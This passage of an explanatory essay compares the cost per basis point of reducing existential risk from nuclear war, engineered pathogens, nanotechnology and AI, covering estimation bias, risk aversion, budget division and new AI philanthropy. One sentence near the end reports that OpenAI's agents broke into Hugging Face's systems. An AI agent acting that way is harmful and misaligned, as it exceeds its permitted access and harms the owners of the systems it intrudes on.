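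Imagine a pandemic that kills half of humanity but leaves buildings, machines and land intact. The three models give different results:

- If social norms determine family size, the survivors have as many children as they would have had anyway. The population stays at half of what it would have been, and the ratio is 1.
- In the model of Thomas Malthus, natural resources limit the population. The survivors have more land each, can afford more children, and eventually make up the loss, so the ratio is below 1.
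- In the Barro–Becker model, survivors are richer and can afford more children, but higher wages make time away from work more costly. With the values Alexandrie and Eden choose, the second effect wins for losses above 13% of the population, so the ratio exceeds 1. It peaks at a loss of about 35%.

They warn against reading much into the third model's exact results. Their more robust example is a nuclear war that kills half of all people and destroys half of all capital, such as factories and buildings. Wealth and wages per survivor would not change, so in economic models without a natural resource limit, people would have as many children each as before and the population would stay 50% lower. In a later summary, Alexandrie adds that none of the three models implies recovery if the disaster also destroys the same proportion of natural resources.

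If they are right, nuclear work is worth far more than extinction forecasts suggest. Suppose a war between the United States and Russia has a 25% chance of happening by 2100, kills three-quarters of humanity, and leaves the population three-quarters lower permanently. The expected loss is about 19% of all future lives, nearly twice the loss implied by Ord's 10% estimate for AI. If $100 million removes 1% of this risk, preventing a loss equal to one basis point of extinction risk costs about $5 million. For a funder who gives permanent loss only a 10% chance, the expected cost is about $53 million, still well below the $182 million implied by the nuclear experts' extinction forecast alone.

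That chance should be kept low because the loss is permanent only if today's patterns of family life continue for thousands of years, or if nothing later makes up the difference. Governments also don't seem to divide their spending as the argument requires. The United States gave up nearly 4% of its GDP in response to Covid-19, while fewer than 50 people worldwide work full-time on DNA synthesis screening.

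Assuming that an effect is permanent can greatly change an estimate, as Alexandrie and Eden illustrate. Saving a life with malaria nets costs about $5,000, and adding one person's share of the world's capital costs another $40,000. If the resulting increase in population lasts as long as humanity does, this $45,000 package produces about 1,000 times as many future lives per dollar as biosecurity spending does in a published estimate. They say nobody should take the figure literally.

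Thorstad also notes that most demographers expect the population to start shrinking by about 2100, and that one projection puts the number of people still to be born at no more than 20 to 30 billion. With 30 billion lives of 100 years each, the health programme's best case would cost about $420 per life-year even without any background risk. Such a small future would reduce the value of preventing extinction equally, whatever the cause, but it would make deaths among people alive now a larger part of the total, which again favours preventing nuclear war.

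### Why the top estimate is usually too high

A funder who compares many projects and picks the one with the best estimate will usually be disappointed, because that project is likely to rank first partly through a lucky error in its estimate. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. The EA Forum's article *Optimizer's curse* reproduces their simplest example. Three options all have a true value of zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85.

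With ten equally good options, the highest estimate would average about 1.5 standard deviations above the true value. If a standard deviation is a factor of ten, as it easily could be for existential risk, the project with the highest estimate will typically look about 35 times as cost-effective as it is. Smith and Winkler (2007) confirm in a correction to their paper that the chosen option is expected to fall short of its estimate by less when the options' true values differ widely.

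The remedy they propose, which Smith and Winkler describe as "disciplined skepticism", is to combine each estimate with a prior, meaning what one would have believed about the project before seeing the estimate. If the prior and the errors both follow a normal distribution, then

adjusted estimate = original estimate × prior spread² ÷ (prior spread² + error²)

Here every quantity is in orders of magnitude, and the estimates are distances above a typical project. A prior spread of 1 means that about two-thirds of projects are within a factor of ten of the typical one. Consider two invented projects:

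| | Speculative project | Well-studied project |
|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | 3 (1,000 times typical) | 1 (10 times typical) |
| Error | 2 | 0.5 |
| Adjustment | 3 × 1 ÷ (1 + 4) | 1 × 1 ÷ (1 + 0.25) |
| Adjusted estimate | 0.6 (4 times typical) | 0.8 (6 times typical) |

The speculative project began with a hundredfold lead but falls behind after the adjustment. If both estimates had the same error, the adjustment would shrink them equally and preserve their order. Noise therefore matters most when a funder compares fields with very different evidence, such as nanotechnology safety and protective equipment. The same formula nearly eliminates Recumbent's claimed lead of 20 orders of magnitude for work on the singularity. With an error of ten orders of magnitude, the level at which he coloured a cell red, that lead shrinks to 0.2 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1.6.

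How far to shrink the estimates depends on the prior, which is itself uncertain. With a prior spread of 2 instead of 1, the adjusted estimates are 1.5 and 0.94, and the speculative project stays ahead. Smith and Winkler's hierarchical approach uses the whole set of options to estimate the spread. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a statistician's blog post, also recommends this approach. It works well when results eventually come in. Nobody has any results for existential risk, so it is hard to tell whether estimates vary because the projects differ or because the estimators made different mistakes.

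The adjusted figures are also medians rather than averages. A funder who wants the highest expected risk reduction should use the average, which again favours the speculative project. Its average is about 33 times the typical project's median, while the typical project's own average is about 11 times that median. But half of the speculative project's average comes from the most favourable 2% of possibilities, the part of the distribution we know least about, so the average is only a weak reason to prefer that project.

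A simpler rule is to require a minimum level of estimated cost-effectiveness and then choose the project with the most robust evidence. GiveWell has argued that this can be rational for ordinary charities. The rule avoids choosing a project just because its estimate is the highest, but it could exclude all AI safety or nanotechnology projects if it requires evidence that none of them can yet provide.

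### When risks affect one another

The price tables treat each risk separately, but humanity can die out only once. Ord estimates that AI has a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century and that engineered pathogens have a 3.3% chance. If the two risks are independent, the combined risk is 13%. Eliminating the pathogen risk would lower the total by 3 percentage points instead of 3.3, because AI would cause a catastrophe anyway in a tenth of the cases where pathogens would have. Eliminating the AI risk would lower the total by 9.7 points instead of 10 for the same reason.

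These corrections are too small to change the ranking. Even a 50% chance of an AI catastrophe would only halve the value of biosecurity, far less than the hundredfold disagreement among forecasters about the risk from engineered pathogens.

The effect is larger when one disaster makes another more likely. Suppose again that a nuclear war has a 25% chance of happening by 2100, and that it would raise the chance of an AI catastrophe from 10% to 12% because rivals would stop cooperating on safety. The possibility of war then adds 0.25 × 0.02, or 50 basis points, to existential risk through AI alone. The nuclear experts' forecast for direct extinction is 55 basis points, so this indirect effect nearly doubles the total. If $100 million removes 1% of that total, the cost per basis point falls from $182 million to about $95 million. That is slightly below the $100 million for engineered pathogens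 on the biology experts' forecast, so the two fields switch order even though their direct risks are unchanged.

The added two percentage points are invented, and evidence for such a number would be very hard to find. A funder can still ask which other risks each field affects. Nuclear war and AI probably affect the most. A project can also lower one risk while raising another. Clatterbuck mentions that technology for making new vaccines quickly might make viruses easier to engineer.

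### Missing feedback

A malaria charity can count deaths in the places where it works, find that its estimate was wrong, and correct it. Nobody ever observes an averted extinction, so an error in the estimate for a nuclear or AI project can last indefinitely. Funders can check only some of the steps between the money and the lower risk:

| Field | What a funder can check | What remains a judgement |
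|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Whether governments adopt a proposal, and whether officials use a new hotline in a crisis | Whether a war would otherwise have happened |
| Biological threats | How many suspicious test orders DNA companies stop, and how early monitors detect an ordinary outbreak | Whether the same defences would stop a pathogen designed to evade them |
| Nanotechnology | Whether laboratories reach technical milestones | Nearly everything about the danger and the remedy |
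| Misaligned AI | Whether companies adopt a method, and how often monitors catch misbehaviour that testers have planted | Whether the method works on much more capable systems |

Intermediate results can expose some bad estimates. Suppose a funder makes 30 similar policy grants, each with a claimed 10% chance of success. If the claim is right, there is only a 4% chance that all 30 fail, so 30 failures would be strong evidence against it. If the claimed chance is 2%, all 30 would fail more than half the time even if the claim were right, so the funder would learn very little from 30 failures. This makes estimates for long-shot projects hard to check, even when success is easy to recognise.

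Good intermediate results also make an estimate less noisy. If tests halved the speculative project's error from two orders of magnitude to one without changing its estimate, the adjusted estimate would rise from 0.6 to 1.5, well above the well-studied project's 0.8. This is a reason to pay for tests before making a large grant. But funders may then favour whatever is easy to count. If a company stops every test order, that shows its screening works on those orders, but it doesn't reduce the uncertainty about how much of the extinction risk depends on commercial DNA.

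Lack of feedback lets errors persist longest where the fewest steps can be observed, currently in nanotechnology and, to a lesser degree, in alignment research for systems that don't exist yet. It does not systematically favour one field over another.

### Funders who dislike risk

The estimates so far assume that a funder cares only about the expected reduction in risk. Many people don't make decisions that way. Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* compares a 99% chance of saving 10 people with a 1% chance of saving 1,200. The second option saves more lives in expectation (12 rather than 9.9), but it will almost certainly save nobody.

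The report distinguishes between people who want above all to avoid the worst outcomes, people who want to avoid spending money that makes no difference or does harm, and people who dislike acting on probabilities that nobody knows well. A ranking that ignores these preferences may mislead a funder who has them, even if the estimates are accurate.

Two of the twelve hypothetical projects that Duffy modelled cost almost the same per basis point of risk reduced. One, at about $139 million, is very likely to reduce risk slightly. The other, at about $145 million, has only a 20% chance of any effect, and any effect has a 45% chance of being harmful, but a success would reduce risk by about ten times as much. The table converts Rethink Priorities' results to value per $1,000, measured roughly in years of healthy life and counting only people in the next few generations.

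| Funder's attitude | Reliable project | Long shot |
|---|---|---|
| Cares only about expected value | 840 | 810 |
| Moderately averse to the worst outcomes | 130 | 130 |
| Slightly averse to making no difference or doing harm | 100 | −500 |
| Strongly averse to unknown probabilities | 630 | −400 |

A negative number means that the funder would rather do nothing. The result also depends on how one models aversion to making no difference. In a second model, even the reliable project comes out slightly negative. A funder who cares only about expected value would give up saving 10 people for certain for a 1% chance of saving 1,000. Under the second model, a funder who would require at least a 3% chance should reject all the existential risk projects in the risk aversion report.

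Risk aversion probably changes the ranking of projects within a field more than the ranking of the fields. Clatterbuck rates a few examples but stresses that the ratings are speculative. In biosecurity, protective equipment and air filtration look good under all three attitudes because they are unlikely to backfire and also help against ordinary disease. Searching for dangerous viruses to prepare for them looks bad because the findings could help an attacker. In AI, she rates governance and evaluations as fairly safe and a pause as riskier, since it might let less careful developers get ahead. She also warns that trying to prevent nuclear war could make it more likely, because governments' reactions to each other are hard to predict.

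Even a funder who mainly wants to avoid the worst outcomes need not put extinction first. Clatterbuck points out that a long future under a cruel AI dictatorship might be worse than no future at all. That funder would want to know how much each project lowers the chance of such a dictatorship, which the extinction forecasts don't estimate.

Rethink Priorities now plans to calculate expected value alongside several risk-averse alternatives and look for projects that do well under all of them. It has no decisive argument for any one theory. This approach clearly favours funding the reliable project over the long shot. The reliable project also has a slightly higher expected risk reduction per dollar.

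## Setting a price and dividing a budget

A funder who has priced projects in all four fields must still decide the most they will pay for a basis point of risk reduction and how to divide their budget among the fields.

### The four fields side by side

The table lists the main worked examples from each field. Each price combines a forecast of extinction risk by 2100 from the 2022 tournament with guesses about what the money would achieve. The last column gives a guess that strongly affects the price.

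| Project | Price per basis point, experts in the field | Price per basis point, superforecasters | Assumption that drives the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear: research for a successor treaty | $360 million | $2.7 billion | $10 million raises the chance of a treaty by half a percentage point |
| Nuclear: crisis communication channels | $32 million | $240 million | $440,000 has a 1% chance of producing better channels |
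| Nuclear: resilient foods | – | – | Share of humanity's potential that a nuclear war would destroy |
| Biological: DNA synthesis screening | $640 million | $64 billion | 10% chance that the donor's money makes the difference |
| Biological: stockpile of respirators | $300 million | $30 billion | The stockpile cuts the risk by 5% |
| Biological: better health systems worldwide | $250 billion | $25 trillion | The programme cuts the risk by 1% |
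| Nanotechnology: monitoring | – | – | Chance that the technology is possible and dangerous |
| AI: alignment research | $67 million | $530 million | $100 million has a 10% chance of producing a method that halves the risk |
| AI: evaluations | $56 million | $440 million | Companies respond well enough to 20% of the warnings |
| AI: campaign for a 60-day waiting period | $190 million | $1.5 billion | An extra year of preparation would cut the risk by a tenth |

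The dashes mark prices that nobody can calculate from the tournament. The tournament produced no forecast for nanotechnology, and the monitoring example's $30 million per basis point uses invented inputs, so it shouldn't be listed with the others. Resilient foods could cost anything from less than $0.6 million to more than $200 billion per basis point, depending on how much of humanity's potential a nuclear war would destroy, which nobody can determine from forecasts of direct extinction. A row for reducing hatred or political extremism would also be blank, because nobody has measured how much such programmes change the number of people willing to cause mass death.

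Crisis channels, evaluations and alignment research each cost between $32 million and $67 million on the experts' forecasts. Any of the guesses behind those prices could be wrong by more than a factor of two, so the order of the three prices means little.

### The most a donor should pay

The maximum price depends on what else the money could buy. NunoSempere, whose funding thresholds came out in 2026 but date from a few years earlier, compares this to buying headphones. He once estimated that a good pair was worth at least $6,000 to him, but had no reason to pay that much when he could get an excellent pair for under $500. Similarly, a funder might value a basis point of existential risk reduction at many billions of dollars and still refuse to pay $1 billion for it while others are available for $100 million.

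The person who started the 2021 forum discussion about the price of a basis point proposed these rules for a large donor:

- At about $100 million, fund the project.
- At about $300 million, lean towards funding if the opportunity is urgent, and otherwise do more research first.
- At about $1 billion, lean against funding, but pay for research and early-stage work.
- Far above $10 billion, reject it.

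These rules apply to estimates that further study is unlikely to change much, and none of the prices in the table is that settled. If we apply the rules anyway, three projects cost less than $100 million on the experts' forecasts. On the superforecasters' forecasts, none does, and only crisis channels cost less than $300 million.

Participants reached their figures in very different ways:

| Method | Price per basis point |
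|---|---|
| Extrapolate from a project that funders had recently become willing to support | About $100 million |
| Divide all the available money by the remaining risk, then allow for diminishing returns | Similar or slightly lower |
| Assume that grants for the long-term future do 10 to 100 times as much good as global health grants | $34 million to $340 million |
| Estimate what a very large budget could still achieve with its last dollar | $20 billion |

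The third method starts from a cost of $4,250 to save a child's life. At that price, saving the 800,000 expected lives in a basis point would cost $3.4 billion, and dividing that figure by 10 to 100 gives the range. The participant who calculated this called it the wrong method, because it assumes the cost-effectiveness that a funder wants to find out.

The $20 billion figure comes from Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, who estimated that research on faster responses to new pathogens would cost about $200 trillion per world saved. She wanted to know whether a huge budget for the long-term future could be spent usefully, and regarded the estimate as conservative. It would be far too high a price for the first grants, because the effective altruism movement then had perhaps $50 billion, which would buy 2.5 basis points at $20 billion each, or 500 at $100 million each.

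NunoSempere proposes a low and a high price threshold, and would compare projects that fall between them to existing work. He sets the low threshold by dividing the money available for reducing existential risk by the total risk, which gives about $5.4 million per basis point. He argues that anyone who finds a cheaper project should fund it enthusiastically, because at that price the movement could afford to eliminate all existential risk. For the high threshold, he imagines 10 to 100 million people working for 5 to 50 years to bring the risk from 100% to zero. Their wages would come to about $3 billion per basis point, and he would reject anything more expensive.

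The high threshold depends on the risk starting at 100%. If the same workforce eliminated a 10% risk, the price would be ten times as high, about $30 billion.

His middle threshold is the price of technical AI safety research, which could absorb much more money. That research should be funded ahead of any project that costs more per basis point. He puts the price between $1.8 million and $1.25 billion per basis point, which is too wide a range to decide most cases.

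### What a government should pay

Governments can justify much higher prices. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, apply the cost–benefit analysis that American agencies already use for road safety and pollution. They consider catastrophes that kill at least 5 billion people. From Ord's estimates, they put the chance of one in the next decade at about 1.85%. Their calculation then runs as follows:

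1. A set of measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters would cost less than $400 billion over ten years and lower the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points, or 10 basis points.
2. Each American would have at least a five in nine chance of dying in such a catastrophe, so the measures would save about 181,500 expected American lives.
3. At $7 million per life, the low end of the US Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
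4. A discount rate of 7% a year for ten years reduces that to $646 billion.

Reducing catastrophic risk by one basis point is therefore worth about $65 billion to the United States and costs at most $40 billion. Shulman and Thornley think a total reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic, which would lower the cost to $8 billion per basis point. About 80% of the American life-years saved would go to people already alive, so even a government that ignores future generations should find the measures worth funding.

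The weakest step is the first, the estimate that the measures would reduce risk by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking readers to imagine many worlds like ours and claiming that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand, which they call a low bar. To break even, the measures would have to remove about 0.06 points, or roughly 3% of the decade's risk. That seems plausible, but there is no direct evidence for it.

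About 94% of the itemised cost goes to biological threats. Nuclear weapons and AI, which together account for most of the risk in Ord's estimates, get up to $10 billion each. So the whole set of measures could pass the test even if the biological part achieved little against the worst catastrophes. Shulman and Thornley argue for the biological part separately. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so lowering the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the biological measures would cost.

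Shulman and Thornley think people who care mainly about the distant future should campaign for governments to use ordinary cost–benefit analysis rather than a more extreme policy. A government that treated the loss of future generations as an overwhelming moral disaster would have to cut pensions and medical care for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would remove it from office. Ordinary cost–benefit analysis would cost taxpayers much less, and they argue that it would reduce existential risk by almost as much. They suggest that governments also fund refuges where survivors could rebuild, if the public is willing to pay for more.

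Their prices aren't directly comparable with those in the table of projects, because a catastrophe could kill most people without costing humanity its future. If one such catastrophe in ten were existential, the measures would cost $80 billion to $400 billion per basis point of existential risk. A private donor should not pay that, but could pay for advocacy. Suppose a $50 million campaign has a 1% chance of persuading the government to adopt the measures. On the same one-in-ten assumption, the donor would pay $1 billion to $5 billion per basis point, and taxpayers, who benefit anyway, would pay the rest.

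### Dividing the money

Suppose the next basis point of risk reduction costs $50 million in one field and $200 million in another. Moving $1 million from the expensive field to the cheap one reduces total risk. The funder should keep moving money until the next dollar buys the same reduction in every field that receives any.

Under logarithmic returns, this rule gives a simple answer. Let k be the number of basis points that each doubling of spending removes in a field, and S the field's spending:

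reduction = k × log₂ S + a constant

reduction from the next dollar = k ÷ (S × ln 2)

The second quantity is equal across fields only if k ÷ S is. Spending should therefore be proportional to k, the field's response to money:

field's share of the budget = k ÷ sum of k over all fields

As an invented example, suppose a doubling of spending removes 10 basis points of risk from AI, 3 from biological threats, 1 from nuclear weapons and 0.1 from nanotechnology. The weights add up to 14.1, so a budget of $1 billion divides like this:

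| Field | Weight | Share | Spending | Price of the next basis point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10 | 70.9% | $709 million | $49 million |
| Biological threats | 3 | 21.3% | $213 million | $49 million |
| Nuclear weapons | 1 | 7.1% | $71 million | $49 million |
| Nanotechnology | 0.1 | 0.7% | $7 million | $49 million |

The weights measure how much spending reduces risk, so a large risk that nobody knows how to reduce gets a small weight. If no nanotechnology project would help, nanotechnology gets a weight of zero and the $7 million goes to the other fields.

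Dividing the $1 billion equally instead of by these weights would forgo about 12 basis points of risk reduction. Using these weights would forgo about the same amount if the true weights for AI and biological threats were the other way round. Doubling the budget would remove only another 14.1 basis points of risk, so either mistake is equivalent to losing about 45% of the money. A funder should therefore shrink uncertain estimates before turning them into weights.

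The split also depends on how quickly returns diminish. If risk reduction grows with the square root of spending, each field's share is proportional to the square of its weight. With the same four numbers, AI would get $909 million, biological threats $82 million, nuclear weapons $9 million and nanotechnology about $90,000. If returns did not diminish, the whole budget should go to the field with the lowest price.

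### When others have already given

The rule applies to a field's total spending, whoever provides it. A new funder should start with the field where the next basis point is cheapest, and give there until the price rises to match the second-cheapest field's. The funder should then give to both, adding other fields in the same way until the money runs out.

Suppose other donors have committed $2 billion to AI, $100 million to biological threats, $50 million to nuclear weapons and $1 million to nanotechnology. With the same weights, the next basis point costs $139 million in AI, $23 million in biology, $35 million in nuclear work and $7 million in nanotechnology. The last column of the table shows the costs if they commit $5 billion to AI instead.

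| Field | New funder's grants if nobody else gives | If others give $2 billion to AI | If others give $5 billion to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | $709 million | $235 million | $0 |
| Biological threats | $213 million | $570 million | $742 million |
| Nuclear weapons | $71 million | $173 million | $231 million |
| Nanotechnology | $7 million | $21 million | $27 million |

AI has the largest weight in all three cases, but a funder who gives after the others may have no reason to support it. In this example, that happens once the others have committed more than about $2.8 billion.

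The calculation assumes that the other donors don't move their money elsewhere in response. Commenters on *Updates on the EA catastrophic risk landscape*, a 2024 forum post based on more than 25 conversations with people in the field, disagreed about how much this matters. The post's author suggested that $1 billion in a foundation independent of Open Philanthropy could be worth several times as much as the same sum added to Open Philanthropy's budget. A second large funder might notice good grants that the first had missed, and organisations would depend less on a single group of decision-makers.

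One commenter replied that Open Philanthropy, the dominant funder, would adjust its grants in response, so the new foundation would pay for many things that would have received money anyway. The author accepted that this would limit the benefit. The effect should be smallest in fields that Open Philanthropy has mostly not funded. The post's example is nuclear security, which by its estimate was getting almost no money from effective altruists and perhaps $30 million a year from all philanthropy.

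### How funders have ranked the risks

Open Philanthropy ranked these fields early on, in a spreadsheet that it drew up before its 2015 review of atomically precise manufacturing. It used verbal ratings instead of prices per basis point:

| Field | Priority (1 is highest) | Risk level | Opportunities for donors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 1 | High | Relatively strong |
| AI | 2 | High | Highly uncertain |
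| Nuclear weapons | 3 | Medium-high | Few suitable ones left |
| Atomically precise manufacturing | 4 | Medium | Few known |

Biosecurity and AI had the same risk rating, but a large donor had just entered AI safety, and Open Philanthropy wasn't sure how much room remained for more funding. Research on governing geoengineering, meaning deliberate changes to the climate, had only a medium-high risk rating but very little funding, and it shared AI's priority of 2. These judgments resemble the division rule, since they depend on others' existing funding as well as on the danger. But a funder can't work out from verbal ratings whether biosecurity deserves twice as much money as nuclear work or 50 times as much.

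The organisation, now called Coefficient Giving, still spreads its money widely. It has directed more than $8 billion since 2014 to global health, animal welfare, AI safety and the effective altruism movement, according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). In July 2026 it raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion. A funder would not divide its money this way if it cared only about existential risk and believed the lower prices in the table of projects.

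The 2024 post guessed that Open Philanthropy was probably right to prefer AI safety and biosecurity to nuclear security. Open Philanthropy's staff also had limited time, and assessing small grants in an unfamiliar field would take time away from larger ones. The post suggested that the funding gap in nuclear security would suit a medium-sized donor willing to specialise.

### The AI fortunes of 2026

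Much more money may soon be available. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November at a value of $1.5 trillion. Its seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price. The company also plans to put 5% of its shares, about $75 billion at that price, into a public benefit fund. OpenAI's nonprofit foundation owns 26% of OpenAI, a stake that *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) values at about $130 billion. These holdings total more than $300 billion.

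None of these donors has said how much will go towards reducing existential risk:

- The founders' pledges are voluntary and revocable, and they have not settled the timing or the recipients, according to Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*.
- Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) gives AI's effect on jobs as an example of what the fund might address. Safety research will stay inside the company, and the fund's shares will not pay for lobbying or political giving.
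- The OpenAI Foundation lists three programmes: life sciences, "AI resilience" and support for civil society. Its first $25 billion is for health and AI resilience, but 产经前哨 (2026), in *OpenAI基金会的资金，会有多少投向AI风险防控？*, an AI-generated summary of public information, gives no split between the two.

Employees also have their own priorities. *AI workers just got together and donated $40 million* (Fore, 2026) describes a wave of donations to improve the lives of farm animals.

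Even a small share of the new giving from AI wealth would make AI safety a more expensive way to reduce risk than nuclear work. Pollard cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that the leading AI firms' valuations could add at least $37 billion a year in intended giving. If 5% of that, or $1.85 billion, went to AI safety, it would multiply the field's spending by 17 from the $114 million a year that Grilo counted in 2023. Under logarithmic returns, the marginal price would rise by the same factor, from $88 million to about $1.5 billion per basis point on the AI experts' forecast. Nuclear work costs $182 million per basis point on the nuclear experts' forecast if $100 million removes 1% of the risk, so AI safety would go from about half the price of nuclear work to about eight times the price.

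Putting only about 0.3% of the new money, roughly $120 million a year, into AI safety would make the two prices equal. The superforecasters' lower risk estimates give almost the same answer, because they raise both prices by similar factors. AI safety spending has probably grown since 2023, so AI safety may already have the higher price. But the nuclear price relies on a guess about what $100 million can do, and each doubling of AI safety spending may now remove more risk because AI is progressing faster.

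But most of the money has not arrived. Many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and a fall in share prices would reduce the value of every pledge. Until then, an extra dollar for AI safety buys more than it will after large donations arrive. It may be especially useful for training managers and grant-makers, since organisations that can't hire and supervise people won't be able to use the later money well. The antipoverty charity GiveDirectly is similarly building up a supply of mobile phones so that it can reach many more households.

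More money should also raise the maximum price donors will accept. If a tenth of the $300 billion went to existential risk, there would be about $18 million for each basis point of Ord's 16.7% total risk, more than three times NunoSempere's low threshold.

### Who pays for scrutiny

These donors own shares in the companies that AI safety groups are supposed to scrutinise. If an evaluator found that a model was dangerous and the resulting delay lowered Anthropic's value by 2%, a fund holding $75 billion of its shares would lose $1.5 billion. Even if everyone acts in good faith, an evaluator that expects to need such a fund's money may choose less probing questions.

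Stan (2026) concludes in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that the money for independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on the value of those companies. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, OpenAI brought in the nonprofit Redwood Research as one of two outside investigators. A $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving funds Redwood. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both list their shares. If strict regulation or a pause lowered the companies' value, funding could fall just when governments needed more evaluators.

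Coefficient Giving's founders, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, were early investors in Anthropic. According to Pollard, a spokesperson said they moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit personally. They therefore don't gain personally if Anthropic's value rises, but the nonprofit will have more to give. Giving shares away also doesn't necessarily mean giving up control. Sataua reports that Anthropic's founders together hold 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, and that each could give away 98% of their shares and still help decide how to cast those votes.

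Donors with AI shares could reduce their conflict of interest by selling some of them and giving evaluators several years of funding in advance that the donors cannot withdraw. A funder without AI shares can also apply the division rule within AI safety. If donors with new AI fortunes pay mainly for research that companies welcome, the price of that research will rise, while criticism of the companies' safety claims and campaigns for binding rules will stay cheap. An independent funder might then have good reason to give nothing to AI safety in general but still pay for those two kinds of work.
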